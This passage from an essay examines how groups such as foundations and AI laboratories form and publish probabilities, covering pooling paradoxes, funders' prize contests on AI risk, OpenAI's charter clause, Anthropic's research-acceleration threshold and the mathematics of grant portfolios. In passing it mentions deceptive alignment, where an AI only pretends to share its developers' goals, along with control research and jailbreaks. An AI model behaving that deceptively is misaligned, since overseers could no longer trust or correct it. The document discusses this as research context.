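A year later the anvil factory fails, so the first bet will pay only if balloons succeed. The stockbroker offers a second bet, which costs $18,000 and pays back $37,000 if balloons fail. The directors' average credence that balloons will fail is 1/2, so the bet has an expected profit of $500, and they take it. If anvils had succeeded, the stockbroker would have offered the same terms on balloons succeeding. The table shows Acme's gains and losses.

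| Anvils | Balloons | First bet | Second bet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fail | succeed | +$17,000 | −$18,000 | −$1,000 |
| fail | fail | −$20,000 | +$19,000 | −$1,000 |
| succeed | succeed | −$20,000 | +$19,000 | −$1,000 |
| succeed | fail | +$17,000 | −$18,000 | −$1,000 |

Acme would accept both bets even if the stockbroker explained the scheme in advance. No director acting alone would have accepted both. Those who expect balloons to succeed, for instance, would have refused to bet on their failure.

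Under geometric pooling, the board refuses the first bet. The directors who favour anvils give a probability of 4/9 to anvils alone succeeding, 1/9 to balloons alone, 2/9 to both and 2/9 to neither. The others swap the first two figures. Pooling gives each of the four possibilities a probability of 1/4, so exactly one factory succeeds with probability 1/2, and the board would expect to lose $1,500 on the bet. The board gets this protection only by overruling all its members, who each put that probability at 5/9 and expect the bet to profit.

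The result also depends on how the directors divide up the possibilities. If they had pooled over only two, "exactly one factory succeeds" and "any other result", they would have kept the 5/9 and taken the bet. Acme has an obvious list of four possibilities, but a foundation has no such list of the ways advanced AI could turn out.

Russell and colleagues prove that no formula avoids these costs. If a group of two treats its members equally and updates by Bayes' rule, it can't always adopt a credence that both members share. And unless one member dictates the answer, a group that updates by Bayes' rule can't work out its credence in a claim from its members' credences in that claim alone. So a foundation that asks its trustees only how likely success is doesn't learn enough to form a credence it can consistently update by Bayes' rule as evidence arrives.

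How much this matters in practice is unclear. No one is seeking out foundations to exploit them with losing trades, but a foundation that averages its members' probabilities could fund a programme one year and something that cancels it the next. Hedden observes that there is little research on how often real groups would run into such trouble or how bad it would be.

### When the staff want different things

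Acme's directors disagree about facts but share a goal, whereas a foundation's staff may disagree about both facts and goals. One officer may care mainly about people alive today and another about the far future, and they may also disagree about whether a given project will work.

In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) considered groups that form their probabilities from the members' probabilities alone and their values from the members' values alone. They required the group to adopt any probability that all its members share, and never to choose an option when every member would prefer another. They proved that a group can always meet these conditions only if it takes its probabilities from a single member. In 1995, Philippe Mongin showed that when members' beliefs differ, a group that maximizes expected value can't always respect their unanimous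 preferences.

Dietrich illustrates the conflict with two gentlemen who are considering a duel. Each is 85% sure that he would win. Both value winning at 1 and not fighting at 0. The first values losing at −5, while the second, who doesn't mind dying, values it at 0. The expected value of the duel is therefore 0.10 for the first and 0.85 for the second, so both want to fight.

If we treat the two men as a group and average their probabilities and the values they place on each outcome, each man has a 50% chance of winning. A win for the first is worth (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5, and a win for the second is worth (−5 + 1) / 2 = −2. The duel's expected value is −0.75, so the group refuses it even though both members want it.

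The group's refusal seems sensible, because the two men agree only because they disagree about who would win. Mongin called this spurious unanimity and argued that a group need not respect it. It can easily happen at a foundation. Two officers may favor the same grant, one because she wants AI development to slow down and expects the grant to slow it, the other because he wants it to speed up and expects the grant to speed it up. Officers may also share a forecast for contradictory reasons. Both may expect a safety standard to work, one because she thinks the laboratories' experts endorse it and are right, the other because he thinks they reject it and are wrong.

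Dietrich therefore requires a group to respect its members' unanimous preferences only when they agree about all the probabilities. He proves that a group can then be consistent over time, but essentially only if it pools its members' values linearly and their beliefs geometrically. A foundation can have its own probabilities and values in this way if its trustees accept that it will sometimes refuse a grant they all want. Hill (2023) looks for a rule that respects consensus in more cases but sets aside agreement that has no sound basis. His approach also lets a member's influence vary by issue, which would suit a foundation where an engineer knows whether a technique works and a lawyer knows whether companies will adopt it.

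### Combining evidence instead of opinions

Hedden thinks the search for a pooling rule is mistaken because a group's credences shouldn't be a function of its members' credences at all. He holds that there is a uniquely rational prior probability, set before any evidence comes in, and that the group should have whatever credences result from updating that prior on the group's evidence. A group that always does this will automatically update by Bayes' rule, so no stockbroker can exploit it.

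This also explains why it can be right to overrule a unanimous board. Suppose someone draws an object at random from an urn that contains equal numbers of black cubes, white cubes, black balls and white balls. One person learns only that the object is black, and another learns only that it is a cube. Each thinks there is a 50% chance that it is a black cube, but their combined evidence makes it certain. Any rule that keeps the group at 50% because both members agree on that number ignores this combined evidence.

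Hedden leaves open what counts as a group's evidence and gives several candidates. Suppose the three trustees from the earlier example, Ada, Ben and Cleo, have all read a laboratory's published papers. Ada and Ben have interviewed its staff, and Ada alone has seen its private test results.

- *Pooled evidence* includes anything that at least one member has, so it covers the papers, the interviews and the test results.
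- *Majority evidence* includes what most members have, which is the papers and the interviews.
- *Common-ground evidence* includes only what everyone has, which is the papers.
- *Structural evidence* depends on how the group works as well as on what its members know. The test results might count only once Ada has put them in the grant file.

Hedden leans towards the structural account, which suits organizations best because a foundation can't act on a result that one trustee has forgotten to mention. His view also handles turnover better than geometric pooling, which keeps a group consistent only while its membership stays the same. Under geometric pooling, the foundation's credence could jump when a trustee retires, whereas on Hedden's view it should change only if the trustee takes evidence away.

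Babic, Gaba and colleagues (2025), in *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians*, turn a similar idea into a procedure they call the evidence-first method. Suppose Ahmed has seen 100 tosses of a coin, 30 of them heads, and Beatrice has seen 10 tosses, 3 of them heads. Both put the chance of heads at 30%, so any average of their credences is also 30%. But an average doesn't show how much the group should change that figure when it sees more tosses. If Ahmed and Beatrice saw different tosses, they should combine them into 33 heads out of 110. If they saw some of the same tosses, they should count those only once.

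In a longer example, Ahmed and Beatrice are hiring someone to develop television series. Each knows eight of a candidate's past shows. Ahmed's eight include six successes and Beatrice's include two. Both start from a prior that treats every success rate as equally likely, which has the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. That gives Ahmed an estimate of 7/10 and Beatrice 3/10. When they compare lists, they find two failures on both. Their combined record is 8 successes in 14 shows, and the group's estimate is 9/16, or about 56%. A simple average of their two estimates would have counted the shared failures twice and given 50%.

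### When judgement does most of the work

Unlike television shows and coin tosses, AI catastrophes have no track record. On the prior that Ahmed and Beatrice used, someone who has seen n failures and no successes should put the chance of success next time at 1/(n + 2). To arrive at the funder's 1 in 100,000 chance in Kosonen's example, someone would have to see 99,998 attempts to avert a catastrophe fail. Nobody has such a record, so a number that small has to come from a model, an analogy or a starting assumption.

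The evidence-first method helps little here, because it requires the members to agree on a prior and, with no observations to combine, simply returns that prior. Babic and colleagues can still set limits on the group's credence when the members know only each other's credences. If two trustees have equally weighty evidence and both hold credence p, the group's credence should lie between p / (2 − p) and 2p / (1 + p), which is roughly p/2 to 2p when p is tiny. If both say 1 in a million, the group's credence could be anywhere from 1 in 2 million to 1 in 500,000, so their agreement wouldn't settle whether the group had cleared a threshold of 1 in a million. These limits also assume that each trustee's number comes from something like a count of successes and failures, which is doubtful here.

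Hedden's view faces the same difficulty for a different reason. Suppose the two programme officers have read the same papers and still give the agenda a 10% and a 90% chance of success. On Hedden's view, at least one of them is irrational, because the evidence supports only one credence. He admits that there may be no definite fact about what the rational prior is, and so none about which officer is wrong. He also says that his theory fails unless there is only one rational response to a body of evidence. Many philosophers reject that claim, and Hedden doesn't defend it in the paper.

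Brössel and Eder (2014), in *How to resolve doxastic disagreement*, represent each person's evidence separately from their commitments about how strongly evidence confirms a claim. This helps the officers see what they disagree about. If one has seen something the other hasn't, they can share it. But if they differ only in how they read the same papers, the foundation still has to find a compromise between the two readings, which means choosing a pooling rule.

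The officers agree that a successful pilot multiplies the odds by nine, but their resulting estimates still depend largely on their starting ones. An officer who began at 1% would now be at about 8%, and one who began at 50% would be at 90%. Several pilots in a row would bring them close together, but a foundation often has to decide before it can run several.

Hedden answers the complaint that his theory gives too little guidance by separating the question of what credence a group ought to have from the question of which procedure will get it reasonably close. He thinks the second question calls for evidence about how well different procedures perform. This is good advice for a foundation, which can record its officers' forecasts about pilots, hires and publications, and give more weight to the officers who turn out to be right. But it can't check anyone's record on averting catastrophes,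 so it has to assume that people who forecast small things well also forecast large ones well. A foundation's credence in its own chance of success is therefore more than a figure of speech, but another foundation with the same evidence and equally careful trustees could arrive at a number ten or a hundred times larger.

### Forecasting one's own decisions

Whether a foundation's programme succeeds depends partly on what the foundation does next, whereas Acme's factories succeed or fail whatever the board decides.

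Suppose a research agenda has a 60% chance of working if the foundation funds it for ten years, and a 5% chance if the foundation stops after one. The board renews a grant only when it thinks success is more likely than not. If the board believes the chance is 60%, it will renew the grant and be right, and if it believes the chance is 5%, it will stop and also be right. The board can't use evidence about the research to choose between the two figures, because each belief leads to the funding decision that makes it correct.

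Pooling can make this worse. Suppose two trustees accept both figures and disagree only about whether the board will renew the grant. One thinks there is a 90% chance of renewal and so gives the agenda a 54.5% chance of working. The other thinks there is a 10% chance of renewal and gives the agenda 10.5%. Their average is 32.5%, so the board doesn't renew. It has dropped a project that had a 60% chance of success if renewed, because one trustee doubted that the board would renew it.

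The trustees can avoid this by pooling their credences about what would happen under each funding plan. In Dietrich's duel, the two men can have credences about who would win if they fought without predicting whether they will fight. The trustees would likewise agree on a 60% chance of success with ten years of funding and a 5% chance with one, and could then choose between the two plans. They would not need to forecast their own votes, provided that they can commit the foundation to the plan they choose.

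A donor outside the foundation can't choose for the board, so the donor has to predict what the board will do. If the donor thinks the board is as likely to stop after a year as to continue for ten, the agenda's chance of working is 32.5% for the donor, even though the trustees can truthfully say their plan has a 60% chance.

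## What probabilities have funders and laboratories stated?

A donor who has to predict a foundation's decisions can start with what it has published. Two large funders of AI safety work gave numerical estimates of the danger. In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, published single figures as its "current position" and offered prizes to anyone who could change them. In March 2023 Open Philanthropy, whose main source of money is the foundation Good Ventures, ran a similar contest but gave only the range of its judges' credences.

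Both asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the Future Fund described as AI that can do any human job for $25 an hour or less. The catastrophe in question was existential and caused by people losing control of AGI.

| Question | Future Fund, 2022 | Change worth $500,000 | Change worth $1.5 million | Open Philanthropy's judges, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | to 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% | about 5% to 50% |
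| AGI by January 2043 | 20% | to 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% | about 10% to 45% |
| AGI by January 2100 | 60% | to 30% | none | not asked |

These figures are historical. The Future Fund's predate ChatGPT, and nobody should read either set as a current forecast.

### Fifteen percent, with a footnote

Nick Beckstead, who ran the Future Fund, wrote its announcement mostly in the first person plural. He presented the figures as "our" position and wrote that "we" would consider them fair betting odds, meaning odds at which they would be roughly indifferent between betting for and against. But he said in a footnote that the probabilities were his own and didn't necessarily represent the team or its funders.

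One commenter found it strange to offer such a large prize for changing one person's mind. If Beckstead didn't control all the money, the commenter argued, entrants should be trying to persuade the other managers and trustees too. The rules didn't resolve this, since they left final decisions to the fund. So the fund had agreed to publish the 15% figure and judge essays against it, but only Beckstead had said he believed it.

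The 15% also assumes that AGI arrives by 2070, so it isn't yet a baseline risk. Beckstead gave no probability for that date, but he described how he spread his credence over the century, with about twice as much probability per year at the start as at the end. If the yearly probability falls in a straight line and adds up to 60% by 2100, it gives about 20% by 2043, which matches his published figure, and about 41% by 2070. The probability of a catastrophe from AGI developed by 2070 is then

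0.41 × 0.15 ≈ 0.06, or 6%.

That is sixty times the 0.1% in Kosonen's example, but it assumes that the Future Fund spends heavily on the problem. If Beckstead expected the grants to help, he should have put the risk higher without them. Subtracting the risk with the grants from the risk without them would have given the fund's chance of averting a catastrophe minus its chance of causing one. The announcement gives only the risk with the grants.

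Beckstead intended the numbers to guide action. He wrote that better answers would change how the fund allocated hundreds of millions of dollars, and he rewarded large changes to his probabilities because they would have clearer consequences for the fund's work. An essay that moved him from 15% to 10% could not win the $500,000 prize, though it might have won a smaller one. One commenter thought this would encourage people with evidence on both sides to present only the side that could win a prize. Another defended paying little for small changes, since an update a tenth of the way to a prize threshold affects few decisions and improves each only slightly.

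Even an essay that won $1.5 million would have taught little to someone with a discounting threshold. If grants remove a fixed share of the risk, lowering the estimated risk from 15% to 3% divides the fund's chance of making a difference by five, which is a small change compared with the range of proposed thresholds. The size of that share matters far more. Yet as another commenter pointed out, the contest did not seem to allow for an essay arguing that AI risk is real but that hardly anything can be done about it.

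In November 2022, before the contest closed, FTX filed for bankruptcy and the Future Fund's team resigned. Beckstead, writing in a personal capacity, added a note to the announcement saying that the prizes would very probably never be paid. The table did not cover the risk that the fund itself would disappear within two months. Anyone who had taken a job or a grant from the fund because of what it might achieve also needed an estimate of that risk.

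### A range instead of a position

*Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro 2023) presented the contest as the successor to the Future Fund's "now-defunct" one. It offered $225,000 across six prizes and accepted work published since September 23, 2022, partly so that people who had begun essays for the Future Fund would finish them. Open Philanthropy (2023) drew the judges from its own staff, including people who worked on global health and people who worked on the long-term future, and kept their names secret so that entrants wouldn't tailor their essays to any one judge's beliefs.

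The published ranges give only the panel's highest and lowest credences. For the risk of catastrophe, these are 50% and 5%. Their average is 27.5%, while geometric pooling gives about 19%. The choice of pooling rule can change a tiny probability enormously, but it would have made only a modest difference to this baseline risk.

The philosopher David Thorstad asked for a broader panel because people who share an outlook tend to reinforce one another's mistakes. Open Philanthropy replied that it had considered outside judges, but it wanted essays that would change its own thinking, and outsiders would find that thinking harder to represent. Another commenter asked why a foundation should act on its own opinion if a more diverse group's was more likely to be correct.

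Staff were suitable judges of what would influence Open Philanthropy, because an essay whose arguments they rejected wouldn't change any grants, even if it persuaded an outside judge. But outside judges might have made the organization's credences more accurate.

Schukraft reports in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the contest drew 135 entries. Most of the winners gave reasons to worry less. One argued that deceptive alignment, in which an AI system only pretends to share its developers' goals, is less than 1% likely by default. Open Philanthropy also gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament on existential risks, and called the tournament the best recent challenge to its views on AI.

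Some readers concluded from the winning essays that Open Philanthropy was becoming less worried. A staff member answered that he wouldn't model the organization as having a single view, and that the essays hadn't changed the judges' views much. The contest was meant to find strong challenges, so it rewarded sceptics. Schukraft also warned readers not to treat the choice of winners as the institution's settled view, because another panel might reasonably have chosen differently. The announcement of the winners gives no revised ranges, so it doesn't show how much any judge's views changed.

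### Dividing the money without settling the odds

Open Philanthropy could make grants without agreeing on a probability because it divided large sums among several outlooks it found plausible, rather than deciding between AI and malaria by putting one credence into one calculation. *Worldview Diversification* explains this policy, which the organization has kept since renaming itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It currently has four outlooks. One concentrates on measurable improvements in human health and wellbeing, another on preventing global catastrophes, and a third on scientific and technological progress. The fourth extends moral concern to animals.

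A worldview in this sense combines moral assumptions with beliefs about how change happens and what counts as good evidence. Two officers may therefore agree that the risk from AI is 15% but hold different worldviews because they disagree about how much future people matter.

Suppose a foundation divides $100 million 60 to 40 between a worldview centred on people alive today and one centred on the far future, and that AI safety is worth nothing on the first worldview and, as in Kosonen's example, 480 times as much as bednets on the second. If the foundation treated the 60 and the 40 as probabilities and measured both worldviews on the same scale, AI safety would be worth 0.4 × 480 = 192 times as much as bednets. The foundation would then give the whole $100 million to AI safety, at least until the good opportunities ran out, whereas under worldview diversification it gives $60 million to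 bednets.

Coefficient Giving mainly defends its policy by arguing that no single scale can compare the worldviews, because they disagree about what kind of thing matters as well as how much. It admits that this is controversial and that its policy won't maximize impact by any single standard. It also argues that each worldview has only a limited number of excellent opportunities, so spreading money across several may do more good even if one scale can measure them all. That argument gives little support for funding bednets in the example, where AI safety would have to become 192 times less effective before moving money to bednets was worthwhile. Coefficient Giving says the argument is weaker when one worldview looks overwhelmingly stronger than the others.

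This policy also lets a foundation avoid choosing a threshold below which it ignores probabilities. Staff who take small probabilities seriously can spend the money set aside for catastrophes, while colleagues who ignore them run a different programme. But readers can't infer the probability of a catastrophe, or the foundation's chance of averting one, from the resulting budget.

Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) contains Alexander Berger's personal forecasts about AI and the organization's plans, but no probability of catastrophe. Berger writes that people who expected AGI soon had made more accurate predictions than he had. He had started each of the last few years half expecting progress to slow down, and now regards continued rapid progress as the default. He says the organization has no single theory of how to make AI go well and is spreading its bets.

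In September, Coefficient Giving's head of AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking reported a similar change of mind in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The organization committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026. One reason for the increase was shorter personal forecasts of the time until transformative AI. Another was an expected influx of philanthropic money, which the field would need larger organizations to absorb. The grantmaking head thought most of the work was worth doing even if transformative AI was far off, so the new forecasts probably affected how quickly the organization made grants more than what it funded.

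A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the officer who investigated it. A donor trying to predict the next grant may learn more from those two people's credences than from anything the organization says as a whole.

### Another project's better-than-even chance

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI commits to stop competing with and start assisting any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but the charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

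OpenAI kept the commitment when it restructured in 2025. In April 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, published new principles. The heise online article *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes them as more concerned with the present than the charter. The charter on OpenAI's website still contained the clause in June.

The clause doesn't specify whose probability counts. Suppose three of five directors put a rival's chance at 40% and the other two put it at 80%. Their average is 56%, which is better than even, but a majority of the directors think the chance is worse than even. The charter doesn't specify whether OpenAI should then stop competing. It also leaves OpenAI to judge whether the rival is safety-conscious enough, so the company could keep competing even if everyone agreed on the odds.

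The clause implies a view about OpenAI's own chance of averting a catastrophe, though it is about neither that chance nor the baseline risk of one. A company that promised to give up a race for safety's sake must think it could sometimes do more good by helping a competitor than by trying to win.

### A threshold that Anthropic expects to cross

Under Anthropic's safety policy, the company meets the threshold for AI-accelerated research if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, and if it is plausible that the automation of research accounts for a substantial part of the increase. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the company's judgement changed over successive versions of the filing for its sale of shares. On November 2, Anthropic said that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On November 10, it said that it had met it, based on its overall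 rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

This is a yes-or-no judgement of the kind that Pettit attributes to group agents. Anthropic made it officially, in a document addressed to investors, so it is almost certainly the company's own judgement. But such judgements can hide a lot of uncertainty, as the company's August risk report had already shown.

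In the public version of that report, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true factor might plausibly exceed two.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the public and private versions of Anthropic's risk report and thought the public one understated the acceleration. It calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that the company had already crossed its threshold by then. According to Zinner,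 most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking it had not.

"Less than two" and "1.97, perhaps more than two" may both be accurate, but they would give a reader quite different estimates of the chance that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. A published probability would have kept that information. If the company had said there was a 40% chance it had crossed the threshold in July, investors would have been less surprised in November.

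The people behind METR's conclusions also disagreed. Chan and Huamani (2026) report for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR's staff spent about 11 weeks analysing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its employees. Most of those who worked on the assessment thought that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain how to interpret the evidence, most of which Anthropic redacted on the grounds that it could help competitors. Four days before Anthropic's announcement, Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already.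 She works at METR but did not work on the assessment and was speaking only for herself.

Anthropic said in the filing that it was still evaluating the practical consequences of its judgement. Its policy calls for recording critical development work and using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems. The policy also includes plans for more security research and more systematic tests of whether Anthropic's models are aligned. Zinner notes that the policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone.

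The threshold concerns the speed of research. Faster research may raise the baseline risk by leaving less time for safety work, but meeting the threshold wouldn't show how likely a catastrophe is or whether Anthropic will prevent one. Whether the forecast comes true also depends partly on Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down. If Anthropic itself slowed down, the forecast might be wrong.

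### Confidence in one's own projects

None of these statements gives an organization's own chance of making a difference to a catastrophe. Anthropic has come closest, by saying how likely it thought one of its safety projects was to succeed. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal, set in February 2026, of developing an internal method for finding jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards) that would do at least as well as everyone in the company's bug bounty programme combined. The work focused on safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" that it would succeed by January 1, 2027, and completed the project on October 6, 2026.

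That confidence was about completing a project. For the project to avert a catastrophe, someone would have to attempt an attack using a jailbreak that the new method finds and the older tests would have missed. Without the project, the attack would also have to succeed despite the attacker's practical difficulties and everyone else's defences. Anthropic's statement doesn't cover these further steps, and its early success provides hardly any evidence about them.

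A more ordinary reason funders don't publish such a figure is that they can make most of their decisions without it. Berger describes Coefficient Giving's traditional approach as "marginalist". The organization tries to spend its money so that an extra dollar does about as much good in one fund as in another, and moves money between funds when it doesn't. This requires estimating what the next grant would add, but not how much worse off the world would be if Coefficient Giving had never existed.

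Berger now wants staff to focus less on marginal trade-offs and more on solving whole problems. He says many of the best grants became possible only after staff had recruited a founder or helped to create an organization, and by then the grants far exceeded the standard for funding. Considering only what the next dollar would achieve would have undervalued that earlier work. A programme officer who takes responsibility for a whole problem has more reason to ask how likely the entire effort is to succeed. A donor who hopes to borrow the organization's chance of success needs to know this too.

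## How large is an organization's chance of making a difference?

An organization's chance of making a difference is the risk of catastrophe if the organization does not act, minus the risk if it does. If the risk is 10% without a foundation's grants and 9.9% with them, the foundation's chance is 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000. The chance that the organization causes a catastrophe is already subtracted, so the figure can be negative.

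The comparison also needs a starting date. If a foundation closed tomorrow, its past grantees would keep their skills and results, so what it has achieved since it opened may be a poor guide to its chance of making a difference from now on. A new donor or employee can affect only what the foundation does next.

### Half the field, a tenth or a hundredth

*What is the expected value of working on AI safety?*, a 2026 post by a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, contains one of the few published estimates that can be turned into a figure for an organization. The student estimates the value of one more researcher, and assumes that each doubling of the total effort ever put into AI safety removes 5% of the remaining risk. This builds in diminishing returns, since going from 10,000 to 20,000 researcher-years removes the same share of the remaining risk as going from 1,000 to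 2,000.

If one organization accounts for half of all the effort, the field would be half as large without it, a difference of one doubling. The organization therefore removes 5% of the risk. The table applies the same rule to smaller organizations, using two values for the risk without them.

| Organization's share of all effort | Share of risk it removes | Its chance if the risk is 0.75% | Its chance if the risk is 25% |
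|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 5% | 1 in 2,700 | 1 in 80 |
| A tenth | 0.8% | 1 in 17,000 | 1 in 500 |
| A hundredth | 0.07% | 1 in 180,000 | 1 in 5,400 |

There are two risk figures because the student made a mistake. The student first used 0.75% and attributed it to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, until a member of the group pointed out that its 2022 estimate was 25%. The student couldn't say where the lower number had come from, and now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. The correction multiplies every chance by 33. It changes nothing for someone who ignores probabilities below 1 in a million, because every chance in the table is above that threshold.

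The 5% estimate is less certain than either risk estimate. It comes from a forum comment that suggested 5% to 10%, and the student found no measurement of it. According to the post, the whole field might lower the risk by 0.03 or 3 percentage points, depending almost entirely on this assumption. (The higher figure is impossible if the risk is only 0.75%.) At the lower risk, the smallest organization's chance in the table would fall below 1 in a million only if doubling the effort removed less than about 0.9% of the risk. That is pessimistic, but nobody has the evidence to rule it out.

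The table also assumes that nobody would replace a missing organization. The student guessed that 30% of a new researcher's work would not otherwise get done. If the same were true of organizations, each chance would be about 30% of the one shown.

A funder's chance of making a difference depends on who else is giving. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026), which recruits founders for new AI safety organizations, starts from the claim that critical problems have no owner. If so, much of what Coefficient Giving pays for would not happen without it. But Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Alexander Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, or four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Even if most of that went to other causes, the rest could give AI safety more than Coefficient Giving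 now provides. Projects that Coefficient Giving turned down would then be more likely to find money elsewhere, so its grants would make less difference.

Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, and it committed $352 million of that in August. It also spent over $150 million on biosecurity in the first part of the year. But it says staff time, rather than money, is the main limit on its impact, so a larger budget would not proportionally raise its chance of making a difference.

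### What spending is worth and what it achieves

Another kind of estimate starts from what people would pay for safety. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. If the danger falls within the next two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year to reduce it could be justified. In most of Jones's scenarios, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified even if future generations are given no weight.

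One percent of American GDP is around $300 billion a year, hundreds of times Coefficient Giving's budget for AI safety. A forum post about the paper, titled *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, puts the shortfall at a factor of more than a thousand. One commenter replied that the calculation must include how much risk each dollar removes. Jones's calculation does include this, but as an assumption, so the result shows how much to spend if spending reduces risk and isn't evidence that it does.

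Two well-known assumptions show how loose such figures are. Greaves and MacAskill supposed that $1 billion would remove 1% of the risk from AI. In a widely cited estimate of the risk from engineered or escaped diseases, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie supposed that $250 billion would remove 1% of that risk. Both pairs chose 1% as a round number for illustration, though removing 1% of the risk may really be 250 times cheaper for AI, since AI safety was a younger and smaller field.

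Better estimates of what a line of research is worth would also go out of date quickly, perhaps before a donor reads them. *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* asks why the field has no equivalent of the best-known evaluator of global health charities. In a comment on the post, Claire Zabel of Coefficient Giving points out that AI changes much faster than global health does.

### A thousand long shots

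An organization with many projects can have a far larger chance than any of them has alone. Suppose a foundation funds 1,000 projects, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. If the projects are independent, the probability that all of them fail is

0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.905,

so the foundation has about a 9.5% chance of at least one success.

Now suppose that all 1,000 projects work if some unknown fact about AI is true and all fail if it is false, and that the probability that it is true is 1 in 10,000. Each project has the same chance as before, but the foundation's chance is now only 1 in 10,000. When the projects work, 999 of them are redundant, because the foundation can avert the same catastrophe only once.

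Most real portfolios lie in between. In each row below, a project's overall chance of success is still 1 in 10,000, but the project can succeed only if the shared fact is true.

| Probability that the shared fact is true | Each project's chance if it is | Foundation's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Certain (independent projects) | 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 6.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1% |
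| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | certain | 0.01% |

A foundation can therefore tolerate some dependence among its projects, but its chance can never exceed the probability of a fact they all depend on. When the chances are smaller, this dependence can decide whether the foundation passes a threshold such as 1 in a million. A thousand projects with a chance of 1 in 100 million each give the foundation a chance of 1 in 100,000 if they are independent, but only 1 in 100 million if they succeed or fail together.

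Kosonen gives an example in which a group's chance of success stays tiny however many people are in it. A googolplex of people (a number with more zeros than there are atoms in the universe) all face Pascal's mugger. If he has no magical powers, everyone who pays him gets nothing, so the probability that at least one person receives the happy days is as tiny as it was for Pascal alone. If the probabilities were independent, as they might be with a googolplex of unrelated muggers, somebody would almost certainly receive the happy days. Under Kosonen's principle that people should consider the group's chance, they should then not ignore it.

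### Is AI safety a portfolio or one large bet?

Some funders deliberately support projects that will probably fail. In a 2016 essay on "hits-based giving", Open Philanthropy said it was open to funding work that was more than 90% likely to fail. It considered a $1 million grant that was certain to prevent 500 early deaths no better than one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. It expected a few enormous successes to make up for many failures, as in venture capital. Its examples include the Rockefeller Foundation's research on crops, which helped to start the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of the research behind the contraceptive pill.

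If a funder makes 20 independent grants, each with a 10% chance of success, it has an 88% chance of at least one success. Someone who ignores tiny probabilities can accept this strategy, since 10% is not tiny. But independence is more plausible for grants on crops and contraceptives, which have little to do with each other, than for AI safety grants, which all address one technology over the same few years.

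Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants differ in what must be true for them to succeed. Its largest so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organization working on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Redwood Research received more than $70 million over two years. Part of its work is on control, which aims to prevent AI systems from doing serious harm even if they aren't aligned, so control could succeed where alignment fails. Epoch AI, which received $68 million over three years, collects data on AI progress that could be useful whether or not alignment succeeds.

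Coefficient Giving also has a team that plans for transformative AI arriving within a few years, while its other AI teams hedge across different timelines. Bets on incompatible futures give an organization an even better chance of at least one success than independent bets do. If the 1,000 projects in the example each succeeded in a different, incompatible future, their chances would add up to 10%.

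The grants' chances of success are linked in other ways too. The three grants above total almost $300 million, so a large part of the portfolio depends on a handful of organizations. In its 2016 essay, Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its program officers were often friends with the people best placed to advise them or receive grants, and that such a circle could become an echo chamber. If the whole circle shares a mistake, many grants will tend to fail at once. Open Philanthropy took precautions but accepted some risk of an echo chamber because avoiding it entirely would mean missing some of the best opportunities.

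Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how AI models work internally, may be an example. In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, Braun (2026) thanked people who had pursued ambitious safety research that hadn't worked out. One reply argued that mechanistic interpretability had probably been bad for the field because of what its researchers could have done instead. If the reply is right, many talented researchers lost the same bet, though others in the field would dispute its claim.

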